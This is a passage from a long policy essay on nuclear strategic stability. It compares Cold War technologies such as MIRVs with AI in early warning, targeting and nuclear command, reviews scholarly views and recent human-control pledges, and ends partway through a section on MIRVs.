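# How earlier technologies changed nuclear stability, and what they suggest about AI

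## What makes a nuclear balance stable, and where AI enters it

Nuclear stability, which specialists usually call strategic stability, means that nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to start a nuclear war or to escalate a conflict into one. Since the 1950s, governments and analysts have judged new military technologies partly by their effect on this stability. Five Cold War technologies drew much of that attention: missiles that carry several warheads, accurate guidance, reconnaissance satellites, submarines armed with nuclear missiles, and early computers. As each entered nuclear forces, people predicted that it would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. People now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), often reasoning from the earlier cases.

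### Retaliation and survival

Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive the attack, so the number of warheads a state has in peacetime can be a poor measure of its ability to deter. If a state has 1,000 warheads, all at bases the enemy can locate and hit, and a surprise attack would destroy 99 per cent of them, it can retaliate with only ten. Another state with 200 warheads on submarines that nobody can find can retaliate with all 200. A state has what strategists call a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force.

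Counterforce makes a nuclear balance less stable. The term means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than on cities, or the capability for such attacks. States that fear counterforce have often responded by hiding their weapons or keeping them moving. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) recounts that better accuracy made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable, and that the United States, Russia and China put weapons on submarines and on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a missile.

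Mutual assured destruction exists when both sides have a secure second-strike capability, so that neither can launch an all-out attack without being destroyed in return. Writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Geist and Lohn argue that it was a condition, not a strategy, and that both superpowers hoped to escape it. One reason was that war could still start by accident or miscalculation. Another was that the American promise to defend Western Europe became hard to believe if keeping it meant losing American cities. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that it took only five per cent credibility to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to provide that reassurance, and Soviet leaders suspected that the arsenal was meant for a first strike.

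### Three kinds of stability

First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side could gain by attacking first, because enough of the other side's forces would survive to retaliate. It concerns a surprise attack in peacetime and depends almost entirely on second-strike capability.

Crisis stability means that a crisis does not itself push leaders towards using nuclear weapons. The standard examples of such crises are Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders were under great pressure not to back down and moved nuclear forces to send signals. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, describes two ways to lose crisis stability. Leaders may escalate deliberately because they no longer believe that devastating retaliation would follow, or by mistake because they misread a signal, received false information or lost control of their own forces. Two states with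 perfectly survivable weapons are safe from a calculated attack but can still go to war by mistake.

Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side sees a need to build more or better weapons to stay secure. Arms races play out over years of budget decisions. They are expensive and, as Chyba points out, a cycle of action and reaction can also end in deployments that undermine first-strike stability. A technology can start such a cycle even if it does not work, and Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as an example.

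A measure can strengthen one kind of stability and weaken another, and automatic retaliation is the clearest example. Suppose a machine fires every surviving missile once it detects nuclear explosions on home soil. An enemy can no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, so a surprise attack looks pointless and first-strike stability improves. But the same machine is dangerous in a crisis, because a faulty sensor or a single unauthorised detonation could set it off, and no leader could hold it back to bargain. The Soviet Union reportedly considered such a system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, but chose a version called Perimeter, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field if the political leadership stopped communicating. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and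 whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

### Four routes by which a technology changes the risk

Chyba proposes a list of questions to ask of any new technology before a state deploys it. The ones that bear most directly on the risk of war reduce to four routes:

1. The technology makes nuclear forces easier or harder to destroy. If leaders expect to lose their weapons in an attack, they have more reason to launch first, or to launch on a mere warning.
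2. It shortens or lengthens the time for a decision. A leader may have only minutes when sensors report incoming missiles, and days or weeks in a slower crisis.
3. It adds or removes errors. Chyba borrows here from the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are especially likely in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for people to step in.
4. It changes what each side believes about the other. A state that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network before an attack.

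The routes reinforce one another. A state that comes to doubt its forces would survive an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. That protects the missiles but leaves less time to decide, which makes a false alarm more dangerous. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* lists launch on warning among the likely responses to new threats, along with lowering the threshold for nuclear use and delegating launch authority to field commanders in advance. Geist and Lohn think Russia has already moved some way toward launch on warning. In their reading, Russian leaders lost confidence in their mobile launchers and reinvested in large silo-based missiles, which they would have to launch during an attack rather than after it.

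Belief in a capability can be destabilizing even when there is little hardware behind it. Geist and Lohn write that a system for tracking hidden missiles "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and they suspect that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works.

A technology's effect also depends on how militaries use it. In an example Chyba gives from before the nuclear age, the British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated it as a scout for its battleships, while Japan and the United States used carriers to change the nature of sea power.

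### AI in nuclear forces in late 2026

Computers have run parts of the nuclear infrastructure since the 1960s, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. The present debate concerns machine learning, in which an algorithm learns patterns from data. Few specialists expect machine learning only to strengthen or only to weaken nuclear stability. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to an argument they first made in 2024, that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

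Early warning is the most discussed use of AI in nuclear systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American systems as semi-automated. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links and procedures by which leaders learn of attacks and order or withhold nuclear use. The United States is modernising its NC3 and has to decide how much AI to include.

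Finding a country's hidden launchers could weaken its second-strike capability. Drones could watch the roads that mobile launchers use, seabed sensors could listen at the narrow passages that submarines must cross, and algorithms could combine the results quickly enough to follow targets almost in real time. Horowitz reports that the US Office of Naval Research has pursued part of this through Task Force Ocean, which sought to build oceanographic datasets and train algorithms to outperform people at tracking.

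Horowitz doubts that such methods could disarm a major power. An attacker would have to track every mobile launcher across a large country at once, pass the positions to its own weapons, and hit the launchers before they moved. Small underwater drones have little power and communicate badly. Specialists at a 2017 RAND workshop disagreed. A group made up mainly of nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could find an enemy's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, replied that the targeted state could keep its launchers hidden by feeding the algorithm false patterns. The doubters seem to have the stronger case for now, at least when the target is a large country that is trying to hide its launchers. Russia and China are alarmed even so, because the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of small nuclear powers, and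 they fear that the same technology could mature into a threat to their own.

AI is closest to actual service in planning and targeting. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* listed intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the applications already moving into the nuclear enterprise. A year earlier Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or its formal decision procedures. The two accounts differ in scope. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was describing the formal command system, and he thought the use of AI in neighbouring systems "all but certain". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit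 organisation in Washington, includes those neighbouring systems, but it names no particular nuclear system and takes its examples of AI in use from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. The evidence of AI in service is therefore good for the conventional forces and intelligence offices around nuclear command, but thin for nuclear command itself, where secrecy would hide much of it anyway.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is also hard to separate from the systems around it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed them. Shanahan worries more about a language model that helps write a routine intelligence assessment than about a machine with launch authority, which governments can fairly easily forbid. The assessment may end up unlabeled in a nuclear briefing, so the president would not know that AI had shaped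 it. He wants officials to disclose every such use.

AI could also advise leaders openly. Participants in the RAND workshops imagined a system that would advise a government on escalation but have no connection to the launchers. If it proved reliable, it could reduce human error, but an enemy might hack it, poison its training data or manipulate its inputs. Nobody has shown that any head of state uses such an adviser.

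Poseidon, an uncrewed Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a very large warhead, needs some autonomy because communication underwater is so difficult. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment. According to Russian media accounts that Geist and Lohn cite, Russia's Perimeter system still exists and uses some form of AI, but these accounts are weak evidence. In the United States, by contrast, Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on board the B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions.

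### Promises of human control

The fullest American commitment is in the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that come before it. Britain, France and the United States made a similar pledge in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, although, as Shanahan observes, that text does not mention AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached a nonbinding agreement in Lima that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

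Governments have been less willing to include human control of nuclear weapons in broader international texts. The US draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included a sentence on such control. The published version, which sixty countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

The American position stayed the same after the change of president in January 2025, at least according to its commanders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep it subordinate to human authority. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid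 AI tensions*).

On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His account, reported by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so the new pledge is broader than the 2024 one, but also vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met that day and announced agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). EconoTimes'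 *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) described the result as general language without specific steps.

An officer who approves whatever the screen shows would satisfy all these promises, because there would still be a human in the loop. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors automation bias, and no government has said how it would detect or prevent it in a nuclear crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on assessments that AI produced, or if AI has sped up events until people need it just to keep pace. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) proposes that states agree on operational safeguards to make the principle of human control more concrete.

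Self-interest may restrain states more than the pledges do. Military leaders like to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and Horowitz argues that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI. By the same reasoning, a state is more likely to take those risks if it fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first hour of a war, as the Soviet Union did when it designed Perimeter.

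### What there is to measure

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there are no cases to count, and the long absence of one is hard to interpret statistically. Evidence about AI is more limited, and Horowitz considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability.

The earlier technologies did leave records. Warhead numbers show whether an arms race followed a deployment, though a large arsenal may be safe. Alert postures, such as how many missiles a state keeps ready to fire within minutes, show how much time leaders thought they had. False alarms show how often machines and people made mistakes, but we know only of those that governments have disclosed, and their meaning is open to argument. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alarms across the region. At Volk Field in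 Wisconsin, the alarm for war sounded by mistake, and an officer realised this before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The incident can be seen as a near-disaster or as a case of the system catching its own error.

The remaining evidence is what leaders and planners wrote, or later told interviewers, about their fears of the enemy's capabilities. They were often wrong about the weapons, but their fears are still good evidence about stability because they chose their forces and alert levels based on what they believed at the time.

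## Three views of what the earlier technologies teach about AI

Analysts who compare AI with the weapons technologies of the Cold War draw three conclusions. Some warn that AI may lead to arms races and dangerous postures, as earlier technologies that threatened retaliatory forces did. Others think that politics, military organisations and countermeasures determined the effects of the earlier technologies. A smaller group distrusts the comparison itself. Several of the analysts below hold parts of more than one view.

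### History as a warning

A state that fears for its retaliatory forces can build more of them, prepare to fire them sooner, or look for new ways to deliver a warhead. Each response may alarm the other side. Geist and Lohn see this pattern in Russia, whose leaders worry about American missile defences and counterforce. One result was the nuclear torpedo Poseidon, which Russia probably meant as a last resort for retaliation but Western observers took for a doomsday weapon. Another was Russia's return to large silo-based missiles with several warheads, such as the Sarmat. Russia had once planned to give up this type of missile under the START II arms treaty, and Western strategists generally regard it as destabilizing because it is well suited to striking first and easy to destroy in its silo.

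In the late 1980s an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use AI to target Soviet mobile launchers. It aimed to use expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews. The AI of the time struggled with such tasks. Geist and Lohn worry that AI may now be getting good enough to provide these capabilities, which militaries have wanted for decades.

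Their evidence about AI came largely from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, which looked ahead to 2040. The first, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They considered four imagined futures: a Russian lead in nuclear arms, a China equal to the United States and Russia, a Pakistani nuclear strike that stops an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea that attacks its neighbours. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a standoff less stable, but they also supposed that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter. The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including more AI specialists than either of the other workshops, who disagreed about whether AI could find hidden launchers. The third, in Arlington, Virginia, put these problems to 15 people, including officials from the US Army and the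 State Department. When asked how they would defeat an enemy's tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI.

Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three groups. The Complacents thought AI would change little, because even an advanced system would lack data and could not tell real launchers from decoys. They also thought a machine able to judge nuclear escalation better than people would have to be better than people at nearly everything. Geist and Lohn suspected the workshops had attracted too few Complacents, since the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

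The Alarmists thought that AI would expose existing forces or otherwise upset the balance, and some of them would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few were uneasy because they had worked on earlier algorithms for related tasks and seen how inept they were. The Subversionists focused mainly on how easily an enemy could fool AI, which they thought could either strengthen or weaken stability. A state that knows how to hide from the enemy's algorithms can trust its retaliatory forces again, but a state that thinks it can blind the enemy's warning system may decide that a first strike would work.

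The Alarmists' best argument is that mere belief in a tracking system can undermine stability. Geist and Lohn illustrate this with a RAND model of an attack on mobile launchers, which shows that the task would remain hard even with perfect tracking, because a launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover the places one launcher could have reached. Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would cut the number to one or two. If the flight took a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough.

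An attacker would therefore have to move weapons close to the launchers, and even then the chance to strike would last only minutes. Geist and Lohn think this would put pressure on both sides. The attacker might feel it had to strike before the chance passed, and the defender might conclude, when it saw such forces gather near its borders, that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Because the weapons have to be close, Geist and Lohn also see an opportunity for arms control, since states could agree to keep them at a distance.

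An argument that belief creates danger is hard to refute because it applies whether or not the technology works. But historians can test it by checking whether states that believed in the threat changed their forces or alert levels even while the enemy's tracking was poor.

Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, state the pessimistic case more strongly. They write that new technologies are affecting stability in ways that mean the assumptions of rationality and deterrence "no longer hold", in part because some of these technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. The evidence about AI does not support a claim that strong, and Horowitz, writing in the same roundtable, is far more cautious.

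Geist and Lohn underestimated the pace of AI in their 2018 forecast. They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI could play parts of a military exercise better than people, and they noted that the AI lab DeepMind was working on the strategy game StarCraft. DeepMind's program reached the top league of human players in 2019. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the average respondent expected AI to take about 45 years to conduct mathematical research. The early end of the range was about 15 years, but AI systems were producing major mathematical results by 2026.

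This progress weakens the Complacents' claim that the problems are too complex for AI. It weakens their point about missing data and decoys less, and it does not shorten a warhead's flight time. No government has publicly shown that it can use AI to track a major power's launchers or submarines well enough to destroy them. The forecast about AI's abilities has therefore come true early, but the forecast about nuclear stability has not yet been confirmed or refuted.

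### Politics, organisations and countermeasures

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge doubts that technology was ever the main cause of escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she asked whether new technologies escalate wars that would otherwise have stayed limited. She distinguished deliberate from inadvertent escalation, and more intense fighting (vertical escalation) from fighting on new fronts (horizontal escalation). For each kind, she considered whether technology was an independent cause or an intervening variable, meaning a link between the real cause and its effect. For example, leaders who already want to escalate may look for weapons that let them do it.

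She tested the framework on three cases from the Cold War. One was MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954 that relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. A reviewer for South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region's strategic affairs, points out that NATO made its threats while the technology for carrying them out was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had improved enough to make the plan feasible in theory, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving the policy, the threats should have grown with the capability, but they weakened instead.

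In the three cases, Talmadge found little evidence that technology was a main cause of otherwise avoidable escalation. She concluded that it was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. She gave more weight to technology as a source of inadvertent escalation, particularly where it makes leaders believe that whoever moves first will gain.

Talmadge selected three cases, none of which ended in nuclear war, so they cannot show how often a technology might turn a crisis into one. Her conclusion also supports the pessimists more than it may seem to. If a technology is sometimes necessary for escalation, then keeping it out of service would sometimes prevent escalation, even though the motive is political.

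The South Asian Voices reviewer thought the argument mostly fitted India and Pakistan. Pakistan started the Kargil conflict in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, but it used an old operational plan and its aims predated its bomb. In 2019 India bombed targets inside Pakistan despite lacking a better fighter aircraft that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, later wished it had had. The reviewer was less sure that Cold War lessons would hold there in future. India and Pakistan are neighbours of unequal strength that often clash along their border, so a small technical improvement on one side could persuade the other that it had to move first.

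Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that the effect of a technology depends on who holds it. He compares this to fire, which bakers and arsonists use to very different ends. In his account, the United States and its allies want to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to revise it. The United States did not use its superiority after the Cold War to attack any nuclear-armed great power, and Kroenig finds it very hard to imagine that AI would lead it to do so. He cites a dataset in which Moscow initiated 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He concludes that new technology in American and allied hands should strengthen deterrence and make war less likely.

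Kroenig worries about a regional war. If AI and drones gave China a real or imagined ability to seize Taiwan quickly, or gave Russia a similar advantage in Eastern Europe, either country might attack. The United States might then defend the victim, and the conventional war could turn nuclear. On this account, a technology can threaten nuclear stability without changing nuclear weapons themselves. Kroenig therefore wants democracies to keep their technological lead and deny military technology to Russia and China, whereas many other analysts want all sides to accept limits.

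Kroenig also disputes the logic of "use it or lose it". He argues that a leader who fears a disarming strike has options other than waiting for it or launching first, and that starting a nuclear war would be the riskiest and most damaging of them. He adds that research on the causes of war links an equal balance of power with conflict and an unequal one with peace. If so, clear nuclear superiority might be more stable than parity.

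This is a good reply to anyone who expects leaders to calmly decide to start a nuclear war, but it does less to answer the fear of accidents, because a state that loses confidence in its forces may put them on higher alert without wanting war. Kroenig's reassurance also depends on Moscow and Beijing sharing his opinion of American intentions, and both already fear American tracking technology. In a crisis, that fear would shape their decisions whatever Washington intended. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 supports Kroenig's warning about Russian ambitions, although Russia did not need a new technology to act on them.

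Horowitz pays more attention to the organisations that would use AI. Militaries want their systems to work, so he doubts that they would automate early warning carelessly. How much they trust a new technology, however, tends to change with time. He describes three stages:

1. In a period of overconfidence, people expect more from a technology than it can do and stop looking for its errors. A military might rely on an algorithm for early warning too soon, or take chances in a crisis because it believes that AI has found the enemy's weapons.
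2. A "trust gap" follows when disappointment or accidents lower expectations while the technology continues to improve. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The equivalent in nuclear forces might be a refusal to use a system that would have exposed a false alarm.
3. With calibration, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

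Horowitz worries most about the overconfidence stage. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task better without an automated aid than with one that was very reliable but imperfect. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz's own research with Lauren Kahn suggests that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI are especially prone to trust it too much, so he recommends training for everyone from warning officers to senior policymakers.

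Participants in the 2017 RAND workshops had similarly agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI made some new capability possible. Horowitz expects generational change to narrow the gap between expectations and reality, but Geist and Lohn were less confident that familiarity would help. Younger participants seemed more comfortable letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, and Geist and Lohn feared that success in everyday tasks such as planning a drive would lead people to trust AI in war before it had proved reliable there.

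Calibration may also be slow in nuclear forces because there is so little real experience to learn from. Pilots can compare an autopilot with thousands of real flights, but an algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated attacks. Horowitz presents the three stages as a rough model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without such a cycle. He also thinks a little distrust may be useful in a warning centre, even when the algorithm is good.

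Horowitz links restraint in automation to a government's confidence in its second-strike capability, so he expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Autocratic governments may have a further motive, since a machine cannot refuse an order or join a coup. These predictions come from theory, and nobody has yet been able to test them. If AI-assisted surveillance made a government doubt its second-strike capability, that government would lose the confidence that Horowitz expects to restrain it.

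AI might also make nuclear war less likely. Faster detection of a missile launch could give a leader more minutes to think, and Horowitz suggests that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that can stay out for months could make a small state's retaliatory force more secure. Geist and Lohn warn of dangers, but they also suggest that better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. The United States could then reassure its allies with fewer weapons, and a smaller American arsenal would reassure its rivals. One optimistic idea was to share an advisory algorithm with the enemy so that it would know exactly what might trigger escalation, although the enemy could also use that knowledge to act as aggressively as possible without triggering it.

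The hopeful sequence requires all sides to have equally good intelligence, to be truly peaceful, and to be right to trust the machines. Rivals seldom have equally good intelligence, and the side with worse intelligence would probably become more suspicious. Better early warning depends less on goodwill, because even a hostile government benefits when its enemy recognises a false alarm.

### The trouble with analogies

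The argument so far assumes that we can learn something useful about AI from the Cold War. Philipp Rombach questions this in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He finds that writers on AI and nuclear command keep returning to a few stories, some fictional, such as the films *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*, and others historical, such as Perimeter and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. He accepts that each offers some insight into automation, but thinks that repeating them so often has drawn attention away from what AI can actually do.

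Rombach bases his case on the work of two political scientists, Robert Jervis and Yaacov Vertzberger, who studied how decision-makers use the past. Analogies save effort by helping people recognise a problem, fill gaps in what they know and guess what will happen next. Vertzberger described how this goes wrong. Someone introduces a comparison only to make an argument clearer or more vivid, but it also makes the argument more plausible, and readers confuse plausibility with validity. They then treat the illustration as proof, although nobody has shown that the two cases work in the same way.

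Jervis warned that advocates treat history as a "grabbag" from which each pulls a lesson to prove a point. That danger is considerable with the Cold War technologies, because someone who fears AI can point to multiple-warhead missiles and someone who welcomes it can point to the satellites that helped verify arms agreements. Both examples come from the same decades and the same two superpowers. Jervis also thought people learn too narrowly from the past and overlook how circumstances have changed.

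Rombach also sees a problem in beginning every discussion of AI with a doomsday machine, because the worst case then becomes the reference point for people's judgements. He takes the idea of a reference point from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Yet Rombach can name only two writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued for an automated American launch system. He thinks the likely uses of AI are more varied and include routine work such as predicting when a component will need maintenance.

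A close enough comparison can still be useful. President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in 1983 and asked John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether a hacker could break into military computers as the film's teenage hero did. Vessey replied a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and in 1984 the administration issued a classified directive on computer security. The film showed the technology of its day accurately. Rombach objects when people apply it to the networks of the 2020s, because its plot depends on dial-up modems and 8-bit home computers.

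This counts against anyone who moves directly from a Cold War story to a conclusion about AI. It counts less against Geist and Lohn, whose main argument describes a mechanism in which a state that fears for its retaliatory forces takes steps to protect them, some of which are dangerous. History can illustrate this mechanism, and can also test it by showing whether states behaved this way. Talmadge used MC 48 as a test.

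Little could replace historical comparison. Geist and Lohn point out that neither AI nor people have a real nuclear exchange to learn from. Analysts who give up the Cold War record must rely on theory, wargames and simulations, all of which rest on assumptions about human behaviour. Rombach's criticism is better read as a demand that people who use an analogy specify which features the two cases share, and check that those features produced the result in the earlier case.

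### Questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, and the earlier technologies offer evidence on the first five.

1. Does a cheaper first strike bring war closer? Geist and Lohn expect a state that might lose its retaliatory forces to feel pressure to attack first or to build more weapons. Kroenig replies that starting a nuclear war would still be the worst choice open to it. Multiple-warhead missiles are the nearest precedent, since they let an attacker threaten several enemy missiles at the cost of one.

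2. Are feared capabilities real? The Complacents thought that the threat from AI was largely imaginary, and the Alarmists answered that an imaginary threat can do real harm. Accurate guidance gave American planners reason to fear a Soviet first strike, and historians can now compare that fear with the missiles the Soviet Union had.

3. Does seeing more help? Better intelligence can calm a government by showing that no attack is coming, but the same pictures can guide weapons to their targets. Reconnaissance satellites served both purposes.

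4. Do hidden forces stay hidden? The Subversionists expect the hiding side to fool the searching side's algorithms, and Horowitz expects physics and distance to protect submarines and mobile launchers. The Alarmists are less sure. Submarines provide the longest record, because navies have hunted those that carry nuclear missiles for more than sixty years.

5. Do machine errors reach decisions? Horowitz trusts militaries to be careful, yet the experiments he cites show that people with a reliable aid overlook its mistakes. The computers of Cold War warning systems made errors too, and the known cases show how people caught them.

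6. Is AI the same kind of thing? Andrew Fishberg, another contributor to *On the Horizon*, points out that anyone can copy or alter software instantly and that inspectors cannot easily tell a military data centre from a civilian one. Participants in the RAND workshops seemed to agree that nuclear treaties were a poor model for controlling AI, although some thought that states could still monitor the sensors on which it depends. Fishberg compares AI with electricity, a technology with thousands of uses. If he is right, a Cold War precedent may tell us something about one use of AI, such as tracking submarines, and nothing about the rest.

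## Multiple-warhead missiles and the arms race they brought

Missiles with several warheads reduced the number of missiles needed for a first strike. The United States first deployed missiles with separately aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. Both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads, but no nuclear war resulted.

### How one missile hits several targets

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. As on any other missile, the main rocket stages burn for a few minutes and throw the payload into space. A small final stage on top, called a bus, has its own guidance computer and low-thrust engines. The bus steers onto a path that leads to the first target, releases a warhead, changes its speed and direction, and releases the next. The warheads have no engines, so each falls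 along the path the bus put it on.

A single missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) could strike targets tens or hundreds of kilometres apart, the Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin write in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, eds., 2016). Older missiles with several warheads could not do this. The American Polaris A-3, which went to sea in 1964, scattered three warheads around one aim point, which was enough to devastate a city but not to destroy separate missile silos.

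Splitting the payload made each explosion smaller. The Minuteman III, the first American land-based missile with MIRVs, carried three 170-kiloton warheads, while earlier models had carried a single 1.2-megaton warhead. A small warhead can still destroy a concrete silo if it lands close enough, so MIRVs became more threatening as guidance improved.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

The exchange ratio is the number of enemy missiles destroyed for each missile the attacker fires. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, all in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo in case one fails or misses. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can target only 500 silos with its whole force, which leaves it with no missiles and the enemy with at least 500. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in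 reserve.

Not every warhead will work. If a missile carries *m* warheads, the attacker aims *w* of them at each silo, and each has an independent chance *p* of destroying it, the exchange ratio is (*m*/*w*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*w*]. With two warheads per silo and an even chance for each, the attack destroys three quarters of the silos it covers:

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
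|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos covered | 500 | 1,000 |
| Silos destroyed | 375 | 750 |
| Exchange ratio | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 8,000 |
| Warheads the defender has left | 625 | 2,500 |

On these assumptions, three warheads per missile are enough to raise the ratio above one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) points out that MIRVs also give the enemy a reason to attack, because a silo with ten warheads is a far better target than a silo with one. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described MIRVed missiles in silos as good killers but not good survivors.

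In the last row of the table, however, the defender still has 2,500 warheads, four times as many as in the world of single warheads and more than enough to destroy the attacker's cities. A first strike looks attractive only to a leader who believes that an advantage of 8,000 to 2,500 would stop the defender from retaliating. But if better accuracy gives each warhead a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target silo, only ten of the defender's MIRVed missiles survive, with 100 warheads between them. In the world of single warheads, 505 would survive the same attack.

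MIRVs on submarines do less harm to stability. The exchange ratio helps an attacker who knows where the missiles are, but a submarine at sea is hard to find, so its crew need not fire early to save its warheads. A submarine in port is much more vulnerable, and one hit destroys every missile on board. Submarine missiles that are accurate enough can also threaten the other side's silos. Arbatov and Dvorkin recall that the American Trident II worried Soviet planners because it could arrive in about half the time of a land-based missile, and from unexpected directions.

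### What people expected between 1968 and 1972

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. By then it had stopped adding launchers, with 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 on submarines, while the Soviet Union was still building both kinds quickly.

The best-known argument for MIRVs was that they would get through missile defences. The Soviet Union had begun building interceptors around Moscow, and a missile that releases several warheads forces the defender to fire several interceptors. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told Congress in 1969 that the United States had to insure itself against a larger Soviet system. According to Arbatov and Dvorkin, Americans greatly exaggerated this threat, and the limited defence around Moscow entered service only in 1974.

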